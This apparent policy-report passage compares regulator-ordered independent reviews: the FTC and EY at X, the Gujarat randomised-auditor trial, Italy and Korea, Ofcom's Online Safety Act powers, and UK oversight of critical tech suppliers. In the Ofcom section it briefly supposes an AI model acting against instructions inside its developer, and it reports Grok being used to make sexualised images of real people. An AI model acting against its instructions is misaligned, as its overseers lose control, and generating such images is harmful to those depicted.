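In July 2023 the company, now called X, asked a federal court in California to end or change its settlement. It accused the FTC of bullying EY into finding fault, citing sworn testimony by David Roque, the EY partner in charge. Roque had felt that the FTC was "trying to influence the outcome of the engagement before it had started". He said that FTC staff had suggested what outcome they expected, and he understood them to mean that EY would find deficiencies. They had also given EY a list of procedures to carry out. The House Judiciary Committee (2023), whose staff had already accused the FTC of harassing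 Musk's Twitter, wrote to Roque about his testimony. Bloomberg Law's *X Seeks Access to Auditor’s Contact With Privacy Regulator* (2023) reported that X also sued to obtain EY's documents about its dealings with the FTC.

The Justice Department, representing the government, quoted other parts of the same testimony. Roque had said the discussions focused on getting the information needed to judge whether the programme worked. He had little experience with government regulators, and he did not say the meetings had led EY to resign. According to him, FTC staff said they would be surprised if EY found no problems in certain areas, given what X had told them, and would want to know why. The department added that nothing in the order stopped the FTC from sharing its views with the assessor.

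Some of what the FTC did was reasonable. The order required a report by a fixed date, and a regulator that knows about unattended controls should tell the assessor to examine them. Telling the assessor what result to expect before it has tested anything is harder to defend. EY could reasonably have concluded that a favourable report would bring months of questions that a critical one would not. In one email, Roque wondered whether the FTC might "create 'other' challenges for EY over time", though redactions hide much of the context. He also worried that an unfavourable report would upset X.

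The fee-and-penalty model can therefore work in the other direction, because an accountancy firm that wants the FTC to approve it for later assessments has something to lose by being too mild. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since EY never wrote a report that anyone could check for undue harshness, and both sides' lawyers chose the quotations that suited them. A sensible precaution would be to extend New York's rule on recording clients' requests to cover regulators' requests too. The FTC could then send the assessor its evidence in writing and ask the assessor to test it, without predicting the answer.

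In its *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied X's request because the duties X wanted to escape came from an FTC order, which the court had no power to change. The court did not decide whether the FTC had behaved improperly.

### Who can change a twenty-year order

X had to petition the FTC itself, and did so on 15 May 2026, according to Budington (2026), in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*. It argued that the order's terms were "imposed on a company that no longer exists", MediaPost's *Musk To FTC* (2026) reports. X also says that the order blocks its work on AI, although its chatbot Grok trains on American users' posts by default, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap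 FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that twelve states supported the petition and privacy groups opposed it. The FTC was still considering the petition in late July, when three senators urged the agency to refuse.

X may be right that some terms written for the old Twitter don't suit its current business well. But a change of owner and the loss of most of the staff are reasons to check how a company handles data, so they support revising the order more than ending it.

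Meta is making nearly the opposite legal argument. Its lawyer has told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the $5 billion settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a decision by the agency on its authority to modify Meta's order. Long orders give companies many years to contest them, and a regulator that wants to strengthen a review partway through may first have to prove it has the authority to do so.

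### Reviewing software that keeps changing

An assessment every two years can easily miss a change that lasts a few days. In November 2022 Musk had Twitter launch a paid verification service so quickly that staff did not follow the usual security and privacy review. People bought verification to impersonate others, and the company suspended the service the day after its launch. EY's report was not due for another eight months.

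Twitter's order partly addressed this problem by requiring the company to assess the risks of each new or modified product before launch and put suitable safeguards in place. An assessor can pick a sample of launches and check whether the company did each risk assessment on time and acted on it. The findings show how the company handles change, so they remain useful after the products change again.

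The scope also has to be narrow enough to test. Google's first assessment covered everything from email to video in 22 published pages, and a later one left out its newly acquired Motorola business for more than a year. Gray suggests assessing each product line separately, which would allow closer testing but cost more. Somebody would still have to check data that moves between products.

Regulators should investigate some events before the next scheduled report. After Musk bought Twitter, the FTC sent 17 letters containing more than 200 demands, by X's count, and questioned five former employees under oath. X called this harassment, but it gave the FTC information that the assessor could not provide at the time. An order could require an early assessment after a takeover or mass layoffs, but the company may be least able to support one then, as EY found. The regulator therefore needs its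 own power to demand answers.

EY's reasons for resigning became public months later, through Roque's testimony. An order could instead require a departing assessor to tell the regulator promptly what it could not examine and why.

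## The Gujarat experiment with randomly assigned auditors

In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, some auditors worked on two sets of terms at once, which makes it possible to compare what the same auditor wrote on each. None of the British or American cases allows this comparison. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial for two years with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

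### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

The rules looked strict. An auditor could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any auditor who filed a false report, and could cut off the water and electricity of a plant that filed no report.

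Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently skipping samples and making up the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and only skimmed them. Factory owners then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, but they lost.

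### The new terms

The trial covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for new terms, which applied to the audits for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 on the ordinary ones. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study, and nothing from the plant.
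- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

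The colleges were certified to audit only a different class of plant, so they had no reason to please these ones. Late in the second year they also back-checked a sample of the plants audited on the ordinary terms. Nobody had warned those plants' auditors, and the results did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay.

### What the auditors reported

The table compares auditors' readings with back-checks at the end of the second year. The first two rows follow from the trial's regression estimates for all pollutants together, and the third covers only airborne particles.

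| Share of readings | Ordinary terms: auditors | Ordinary terms: back-checks | New terms: auditors | New terms: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Particles: just under the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the ordinary terms and by about five under the new terms, a fall of roughly 80%.

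Auditors who invented readings tended to put them just under the limit, so that the plant appeared to comply without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks did not show this cluster of readings, as they would have if plants had really been cutting pollution just enough to comply. The cluster shrank under the new terms but did not disappear, so some auditors were still making up numbers.

Plants knew when the auditor would visit but not when the colleges would, so a plant could have run its filters harder on audit day and got an accurate low reading. This probably explains little of the 29-point gap, because plants on the new terms also knew their audit dates and had more reason to prepare for a strict auditor.

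The best evidence that the terms mattered comes from audit firms that worked for both groups of plants, as 15 of the 34 firms did in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant on the new terms than at a plant in the other group. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Whether the plants polluted less

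A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

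The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many stayed over the limit. The regulator was also most likely to punish these plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely. The report on RBS was also severe, but the FCA concluded that it had no rule under which to punish the bank's main failings.

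The researchers tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

### Which part did the work

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers thought that each part depended on the others. Without back-checks, auditors can keep the higher pay and do no better work. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. An auditor assigned at the old price could not afford to take the samples. In the fee-and-penalty model, assignment and central payment reduce the fees an auditor loses by reporting honestly, while back-checks raise the chance of detection.

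The timing gives some clues about the effects of the separate parts. Auditors on the new terms reported higher pollution from the first season, a year before the bonus existed. When the bonus began, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, after allowing for earlier trends. But every auditor on the new terms became eligible at the same moment, so anything else that changed then could also have caused the rise.

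There is less evidence on back-checks, but it is more relevant to Britain. Once the colleges started visiting plants that still chose and paid their auditors, reports on those plants were more accurate if the auditor had recently had a client back-checked. Back-checks may therefore do some good even when the firm chooses and pays its auditor.

Inventing a reading is also a cruder offence than most of what reviewers of banks have done. A bonus or the fear of discovery will influence an auditor who knowingly writes down a number without taking a sample, but may not influence a consultant who sincerely interprets ambiguous evidence in the client's favour.

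### Changing who chooses, in Italy and Korea

A national reform in Italy came closer to testing random assignment alone. Italian towns must have their budgets audited, and until 2012 the mayor in practice chose the auditor. The reform replaced this choice with a computerised random draw, starting in each town when the current auditor's three-year term ended. Auditors' pay stayed within the same narrow national limits. Because terms ended at different times, researchers could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so.

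Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The reform also nearly ended reappointment, which had happened 57% of the time, so towns lost control over auditors' later work as well as their selection. The prospect of later work seems to have mattered, because the improvement was larger in towns whose last hand-picked auditor was in a first term and could still hope for a second.

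Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found nearly the opposite. Towns' reported surpluses fell, and more towns showed signs of financial distress. They concluded that the new auditors were forcing towns to admit to problems that the old ones had let them hide. They tested this with Benford's law, which predicts how often each first digit should appear in unmanipulated figures. After the reform, the accounts of towns in central and southern Italy fitted the prediction better, but the fit did not change across the country as a whole.

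The two studies may conflict partly because they measured surpluses differently and compared different sets of towns. But one treats healthier accounts as a sign of independent auditing, while the other treats weaker accounts as the sign, and it is hard to say which is right without back-checks. The Gujarat experiment settled that question by using a second set of readings as back-checks.

South Korea's experience suggests that assigning auditors is not enough on its own. Until 1984 the accountants' professional body assigned auditors to companies, and the system had a poor reputation because auditors had no incentive to improve. Since 1991 the financial regulator has chosen auditors for some companies it considers risky. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found that managers of these companies did less to inflate their profits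 than managers of companies that chose their own auditors.

Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, reproduced that result, but it changed when they also compared each company with itself in years when it chose its own auditor. In that comparison, auditors chosen by the regulator worked fewer hours, and the companies' profits depended more on discretionary accounting adjustments. Neither comparison isolates the effect of who chose the auditor, since a company's accounts may be worse in the years when the regulator is worried about it.

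The Korean regulator's appointments usually lasted only a year or two. Afterwards, companies kept the appointed auditor slightly more than half the time, so an auditor could still hope to keep the client by being agreeable. This might explain the weak results, although Bae and colleagues found similar results where the appointment lasted more than three years and the auditor had to rotate off.

In 2019 Korea added a periodic system, in which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator chooses for the next three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, associate it with better reporting. But Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* describes findings that companies' accounts had already improved in the year before the regulator's auditor arrived. Companies argue that the prospect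 of any new auditor would have had this effect. If so, a successor can serve as a kind of back-check, since another auditor will soon examine the same books.

There is less evidence on the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. But a company that pays for its rating normally chooses the agency too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of paying from the effect of choosing.

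Gujarat's regulator extended the reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed cost, according to J-PAL. The trial paid for audits with outside money, so its results do not show how well this version works. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment and leave audit fees to later guidelines. The rules also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply.

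### What a skilled person review has and lacks

| Feature tested in Gujarat | Skilled person review under section 166 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Absent. The firm usually proposes the reviewer and the FCA approves; occasionally the FCA appoints |
| Payment from a central pool | Absent. The firm pays the reviewer, or repays the FCA |
| Flat fee set in advance | Absent. The fee varies with the review |
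| Random back-checks | Absent. The FCA can call for drafts and working papers, but no rule provides for repeating the work |
| Bonus for accuracy | Absent |

The British model most resembles the Gujarat arrangement in the few reviews where the FCA appoints the reviewer itself, as it did at RBS. Korea's regulator appoints auditors on a far larger scale, choosing them for 1,859 companies in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *1,859 Companies Designated for Auditors Last Year... Up 11.5% from Previous Year* (2025).

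A random draw could work in Britain if the FCA drew only from suppliers on its panel that had passed the checks on skill and conflicts of interest. Skill would still matter, because Vannutelli wrote in a later summary that the Italian reform achieved more where the auditor had more expertise. Duflo and colleagues also suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, but this matters less for a single review by a newcomer.

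Back-checks would be affordable. A 20% rate would have covered about six of the 31 reviews in 2025/26. If each check repeated a tenth of the work and cost a tenth of the average £2.5 million bill, the total would have been about £1.5 million for the year.

A judgement about governance has no true value to measure, but a second team can still repeat some of a reviewer's work. At RBS, for example, Promontory sorted 207 customer files into four groups, and a second team could have sorted 20 of them without seeing the first team's answers. Two honest teams would sometimes disagree, just as a plant's pollution varies between visits. The Gujarat bonus formula dealt with such variation by averaging over nine pollutants, so chance differences tended to cancel out. A regulator could likewise ignore single disagreements and check whether the first team's answers consistently favoured the firm.

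An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. If reviewers earned more for agreeing with a second reviewer, their safest course would be to write what most consultants would write, and a reviewer who noticed something others would miss could lose money by reporting it.

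## Ofcom's power under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom can order much the same kind of review as the FCA, but of online platforms, search engines and some AI chatbots. There appears to be no public report of it doing so. When planning how to use the power, Ofcom considered the FCA's process and rejected part of it.

### What section 104 allows

Under section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can order a report only if it considers this necessary for one of two purposes. The first is to help it identify and assess a company's failure, or possible failure, to meet its duties under the Act. The second is to help it understand how likely a company is to fail and what would reduce the risk, but this applies only if Ofcom considers that the company may be at risk of failing. Ofcom therefore cannot send in a reviewer simply to learn how a business works, although a regulator could probably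 say that almost any large platform "may be at risk".

The duties a report can examine include those on risk assessments, illegal content, children's safety, users' complaints, fraudulent advertising and record-keeping. Appointments work as they do under section 166. Ofcom either appoints the skilled person itself or lets the company do so, subject to Ofcom's approval. Either way, Ofcom specifies what the report must explore.

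More people have to help the reviewer than under section 166. The duty covers the company, its suppliers, anyone who works or used to work for it, and other providers of internet services. Former staff can matter a great deal, as the RBS and Twitter cases suggest. Other internet services could help when harm moves between platforms. For example, if adults were meeting children in an online game and then moving them to a messaging app, a reviewer of the game could ask the app's owner what happened next.

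Ofcom can take enforcement action against anyone who fails to give the help that a skilled person reasonably requires. The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025). The guidance lists no criminal offence specific to section 104, but a company that knowingly gives false information in reply to a formal demand from Ofcom commits a crime. A manager may therefore run less personal risk by misleading a skilled person than by misleading Ofcom. Ofcom could narrow this gap by formally demanding that the company confirm the most important facts.

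The company pays the skilled person directly, and courts throughout the United Kingdom can enforce the debt. This protects a reviewer better than the FCA's compulsory contract terms do. But even a reviewer appointed by Ofcom must bill the company it has just criticised, which Promontory did not have to do at RBS.

Section 104 also lacks some of the protections in the FCA's rules. It does not require a reviewer to report serious breaches outside the scope of the review, or to hand over drafts that the company has seen. Ofcom would have to secure these terms each time it appointed or approved a reviewer.

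### How Ofcom expects to choose and supervise reviewers

In its non-binding guidance, Ofcom says it expects to order these reports less often than it demands information, and typically in serious or complex cases. It might do so, for example, when it needs independent expert analysis to judge how bad a problem is, when a company cannot or will not supply the necessary information, or when the subject requires technical skills that Ofcom lacks. It would normally talk to the company first.

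Ofcom is likely to accept only a reviewer who is independent of the company or can otherwise show that no conflict of interest could arise. The reviewer must also have safeguards to keep confidential information from reaching anyone but Ofcom. When Ofcom consulted on the guidance, Meta complained that it was unclear how Ofcom would judge independence. Ofcom replied that it would decide case by case. The OCC's standards for bank consultants, by contrast, list the factors the OCC considers. Deciding case by case lets Ofcom deal with unusual conflicts, but it gives outsiders no standard for judging whether an approval was sound.

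The trade association techUK wanted Ofcom and the company to choose the reviewer together, because companies know who has the right expertise. The children's charity NSPCC thought it could be wrong to let a company choose when there were doubts about its compliance. Both concerns were reasonable, since people who understand a platform's systems well may have learned about them by working for platforms. Ofcom kept the option of choosing the reviewer itself as well as the option of letting the company propose one. If it rejects the company's candidate, it can nominate someone else, which gives the company a reason to propose a credible candidate first.

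Another respondent asked for a price cap for small and medium-sized services, fearing open-ended bills because neither Ofcom nor the reviewer would have an incentive to limit the cost. Ofcom answered that the Act gives it no power to set a cap, but it amended the guidance to let companies consider cost when they propose a reviewer. Considering cost is reasonable for a small forum, but a cheap review may be superficial, as many of the audits in Gujarat were. Before approving a low bid, Ofcom could ask how many days of work and which tests the price covers.

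Ofcom differs most from the FCA in how it treats draft reports. Meta asked for an explicit right to comment on a draft before Ofcom received it, and the bankers' association UK Finance suggested following the FCA's process. Ofcom said it would generally not let companies comment at that stage, because they could respond later if it proposed to act on the report.

This makes it harder for a company to do what Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi did when it got PwC to remove a warning. But a factual mistake may reach Ofcom uncorrected, and the company may never get to respond to a report that Ofcom uses only to decide where to look next. The guidance also does not stop a reviewer hired by the company from discussing the findings with it informally. I would prefer to let the company correct facts in writing and have the reviewer record every request, as New York required of Promontory.

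Ofcom will typically ask to see a draft and may want regular progress updates. This lets it influence the wording, which the company formally cannot do, so the reviewer should record Ofcom's requests too.

Ofcom does not generally intend to publish skilled persons' reports. If a report leads to enforcement, some of its findings may appear in the published decision. If Ofcom takes no action, users and researchers will probably never see the report, so they cannot check whether it was too lenient.

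In response to a question from Meta, Ofcom confirmed that nobody has to give a skilled person legally privileged material. Sending a document to a lawyer does not by itself make it privileged. A company that withholds privileged material from Ofcom should describe the material and explain why it claims privilege. Ofcom could usefully ask for the same when a company withholds material from a skilled person.

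### The compulsory report before a technology notice

Issuing a "technology notice" under section 121 is the only decision that Ofcom cannot take without a skilled person. With this notice, Ofcom can order a platform or search engine to use approved technology that detects terrorist or child sexual abuse material. It can also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find technology that detects child sexual abuse material. For child sexual abuse material, a notice to a platform can cover private messages as well as public posts.

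This worries people who rely on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Ofcom's consultation on its plans received more than 800 responses, 782 of them through a campaign supporting such encryption, according to its annual report to Parliament on these notices (Ofcom, 2026).

Section 122 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to appoint the skilled person itself, which removes the company's influence over the choice but increases Ofcom's. The skilled person advises Ofcom on whether to use one of its most intrusive powers, and a consultancy that wants more work from Ofcom may hesitate to say that the detection technology would not work. Someone with enough expertise to judge the technology may also have built or sold it, so Ofcom should check for ties to suppliers as well as to the company under review.

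Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must send the company a warning that summarises the skilled person's report, and the company can respond. Ofcom must also be satisfied that the notice is necessary and proportionate, considering factors such as how common the material is on the service and what the company already does about it. But Ofcom's summary could play down the reviewer's doubts, so giving the company the full report, with confidential material about others removed, would be a better check.

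In February 2026 Ofcom reported that this part of the Act was "not active". Several things had to happen first:

1. Ofcom had to advise the government on how accurate detection technology must be. It planned to do so by April 2026, and to publish its final guidance on the notices at the same time.
2. The Secretary of State, the minister responsible, had to approve and publish the standards.
3. Before ordering the use of a particular technology, Ofcom or a body it appointed had to test that technology against the standards and accredit it.

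Ofcom said it could consider an accreditation scheme only after the second step. An order to develop or find technology does not require accreditation, so the first compulsory skilled person's report could come from such a case.

### No reported use

As far as the public record shows, Ofcom has enforced the Online Safety Act without using skilled persons. *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) records 18 fines and investigations into nearly 100 services in the year to March 2026, but its account of online safety enforcement does not mention a report under section 104. Ofcom may still have used the power, since it does not normally publish the reports. The FCA publishes the number and cost of its reports, but Ofcom's guidance does not commit it to doing the same.

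Many of the early cases did not need an outside expert. Ofcom opened investigations into more than 80 pornography sites, mostly over whether they had effective age checks, and its own staff can usually see whether a site has them. It fined other companies for ignoring its demands for information.

Ofcom has also checked companies' risk assessments itself, which is work that a skilled person could have done. In 2025 it collected more than 100 of these assessments, in which companies set out the dangers on their services and what they do about them. According to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, Ofcom's analysis found that companies often explained poorly how they knew that their safety measures worked. Two-thirds of the assessments did not name the person responsible. In October 2026 Ofcom opened a formal case on whether Meta had met its duties to assess risks from illegal content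 and risks to children, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026).

In other cases, Ofcom has obtained changes by dealing with companies directly. Under a programme that began in September 2026, it approached 25 services it considered high risk. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's log of events under the Act, several of them began adopting a system for recognising known intimate images, and several others blocked British users.

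In May 2026, X agreed to meet targets for handling users' reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, and to send its own performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). Its first report, in October, showed that it was reviewing content faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively it removed illegal posts, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. X's figures can show how fast it decides, but an outsider has to look at the posts to know whether it decides correctly. A skilled person could do this by taking a random sample of the posts that X left up and judging each one again without seeing X's decision.

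### What Ofcom can do without an outside reviewer

Ofcom has stronger technical powers than most of the regulators discussed so far. The table uses its 2025 guidance for the first three columns.

| Power | Who does the work | What Ofcom gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required test | The company, following Ofcom's instructions | Results, usually as totals or averages | The company runs the test and can prepare for it |
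| Remote viewing | Someone authorised by Ofcom watches live | A view of an algorithm or test as it runs | The observer must know what to look for |
| Audit | People authorised by Ofcom | Documents, demonstrations and interviews | Staff can decline an interview |
| Skilled person's report | An outside expert | Analysis and recommendations | The expert may want work from the company or Ofcom |

When Ofcom requires a company to run a test, it can supply the data or specify which data the company must use. It expects the company to use a separate test system where one exists, so that ordinary users notice nothing. Suppose Ofcom wanted to know whether an image generator would undress people in photographs. It could supply 1,000 requests using pictures of invented adults and have the company count how many the system fulfilled. After the company changed the system, Ofcom could order the same test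 again. If someone from Ofcom watched the test live, the company would find it harder to misreport the result.

When Ofcom knows exactly what to measure, a test like this is probably better than a skilled person's report. It is likely to be cheaper, and it gives a consultant less room to soften the findings. An outside reviewer is more useful when Ofcom does not yet know what to ask, or when the answer depends on judgement. A test can show that a safety filter fails 8% of the time, but not whether the company should have expected this or which of three possible repairs would work best.

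Ofcom can investigate some of those questions itself. An audit requires at least 28 days' notice and lets Ofcom's people inspect premises, copy documents and watch systems running. Once Ofcom has opened an investigation, it can also compel current and former employees to answer questions. An advantage of section 104 is that former employees must help a skilled person even if Ofcom has not opened an investigation.

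Ofcom has less financial reason than the FCA to use skilled persons, because it can charge a company some or all of the reasonable costs of an audit. Staff numbers are a more serious constraint. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that Ofcom had 450 people working on online safety and would need more resources (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He also said that two Ofcom lawyers were facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X in court that week.

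These powers could also make a skilled person's report more reliable. If a skilled person reported that a platform's filter caught 95% of known abuse images, Ofcom could order the company to run the filter again on a new set of images while an official watched. This would check the reviewer's figures, but not anything the report left out.

### Which AI chatbots the power reaches

The Grok case is the clearest example of an AI problem that Ofcom did not understand at first. In late 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Speaking about what Grok had done, Cheshire told MPs, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know".

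A skilled person might have discovered this earlier if Ofcom had ordered a review when X was adding the feature. The second purpose in section 104 allows such a review before anything has gone wrong, if Ofcom sees a possible risk of failure. Ofcom would first have to know the feature was coming. Ofcom (2025) said in its December bulletin that it would monitor whether companies properly assessed the risks before making significant changes, such as adding AI features. A weak or missing assessment would be a good reason to order a review. Once the images were spreading, a review would probably have been too slow to help with the immediate problem.

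Ofcom investigated X because people were sharing the images on its platform. In January, Ofcom was still assessing whether xAI, the company that provides Grok, had compliance issues that warranted an investigation. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case against X to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that, as the Act stood in early 2026, it covered a chatbot only if the service let users interact with one another, offered a search function or produced pornographic material. Many chatbots fell partly or entirely outside it. The Act did reach some smaller AI companies, such as Novi, which runs a companion chatbot and faced action from Ofcom over age checks. But a chatbot that talked with one user at a time and answered only from what its model had learned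 could fall outside the Act, however many people used it. In that case, Ofcom could not order a skilled person's report on its provider.

A law that placed every chatbot provider under the same duties would probably bring them all within section 104, but a skilled person could examine only those duties. Ofcom could commission a report on whether a chatbot shows children material about self-harm. Section 104 would not let it commission one on whether the developer protects its models from theft, or could stop a model that was acting against instructions while running inside the company.

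## British powers that already reach companies developing AI

Companies that develop AI may also supply banks, dominate digital markets or process personal data, and the regulators of those activities have their own versions of Ofcom's power.

### Suppliers that finance depends on

Many banks run their systems on computers rented from a few cloud companies, so a failure at one supplier could disrupt many banks at once. Since 2023 the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* has let the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England then oversee the supplier directly.

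The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover cloud businesses belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In November the Treasury added BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

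Under section 312P, each of the three regulators can order a skilled person review of a critical third party or of anyone connected with it. Connected persons include other companies in the supplier's group, whoever controls the supplier, and its employees and agents. Former members of these categories can count too. For example, the Treasury designated Google Cloud EMEA Limited, which is in the same group as Google DeepMind, the developer of the Gemini models. A regulator could therefore order DeepMind itself to provide a report.

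The definition may also cover OpenAI. Under section 421 of the Act, a group includes any company in which one of its members holds a "participating interest", which the law presumes when the member holds 20% or more of the shares. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025. If it still holds that much, OpenAI counts as connected unless someone shows that Microsoft does not hold the shares for long-term influence.

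### What the review may cover

The permitted subject of a review is much narrower than the list of companies that can be reviewed. The FCA can order a report only if it reasonably requires one for its work on critical third parties, according to *CTPS 13 Reports by skilled persons* (2025), the chapter of its rulebook on these reviews. The PRA and the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS7/24 (November 2024) expects a supplier to open its records to the reviewer if they "relate to the provision of a material service". The FCA's chapter mentions "accounting and other records" without that limit, so a reviewer working for the FCA may have a slightly better claim to see other files.

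The regulators have said that they will oversee only the services that finance depends on. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) describes oversight of suppliers only "in respect of their systemic third party services", and the UK government has confirmed that this oversight does not extend to the suppliers' wider operations.

A review could still examine an AI model that is part of such a service. Suppose several large banks used a Google model to screen payments for fraud and could not process payments without it. A reviewer could ask how Google tests a new version before replacing the old one, how quickly the banks could switch back, and what would happen if the model began blocking ordinary payments. If DeepMind held the answers, the reviewer could seek them there. The FCA's *AI Update* said in April 2024, before the rules were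 final, that the regime was broad enough to cover problems such as bias or unreliability in a model that many firms shared.

An unreleased model that no bank uses probably falls outside the regime, though the Act leaves some room to argue otherwise. Section 312N lets a regulator direct a critical third party to do anything that appears necessary or expedient to advance the regulator's objectives, and it does not mention services to finance. A regulator might claim that, before deciding whether to give such a direction, it needed a report on whether the model could break into banks' systems. The supplier would have a strong reply, because the Treasury's test for designation concerns the failure of services that the supplier provides.

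This limit matters because a model can endanger banks that have never bought it. In April 2026 Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" with its Mythos model, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The danger was that attackers might use Mythos, which a regime that covers suppliers' reliability does not address.

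### Who chooses and who pays

The regulator has the same options for appointing a reviewer as it has with a bank. Whichever option it uses, the supplier pays for the report, or the connected company pays if the regulator ordered the report from that company.

These reviews give the regulator more control than an ordinary section 166 review in two ways. Under SS7/24, a supplier that proposes candidates must submit a shortlist from the regulators' approved panel, whereas a bank can propose a single consultancy from outside the panel. All three regulators also expect the reviewer to send them an identical copy of any draft when the supplier receives it. In an ordinary review, the FCA has to ask for drafts. With automatic copies, New York's regulator would have seen the warning that PwC deleted from its report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi.

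These protections are weaker when the regulator orders the report from another company in the group. The compulsory contract terms, such as the waiver of confidentiality, bind only the critical third party. The PRA and the Bank "expect" a connected company to use similar terms, but don't require it. A report commissioned by DeepMind could have weaker contract terms than one commissioned by Google Cloud, although DeepMind's records would reveal more about how a model behaves.

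If a review uncovers a serious breach, the regulators can publicly criticise the supplier, attach conditions to its services or ban financial firms from using them. But they cannot impose a ban that would threaten financial stability, so they would find it hardest to ban the suppliers that banks most depend on. They could more realistically threaten to direct such a supplier to fix the problem.

### Why no specialist AI developer is on the list

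None of the nine designated suppliers specialises in developing AI, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft build models as well as renting out computers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence, Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports. The Treasury has since made two rounds of designations, which covered the cloud companies but not developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

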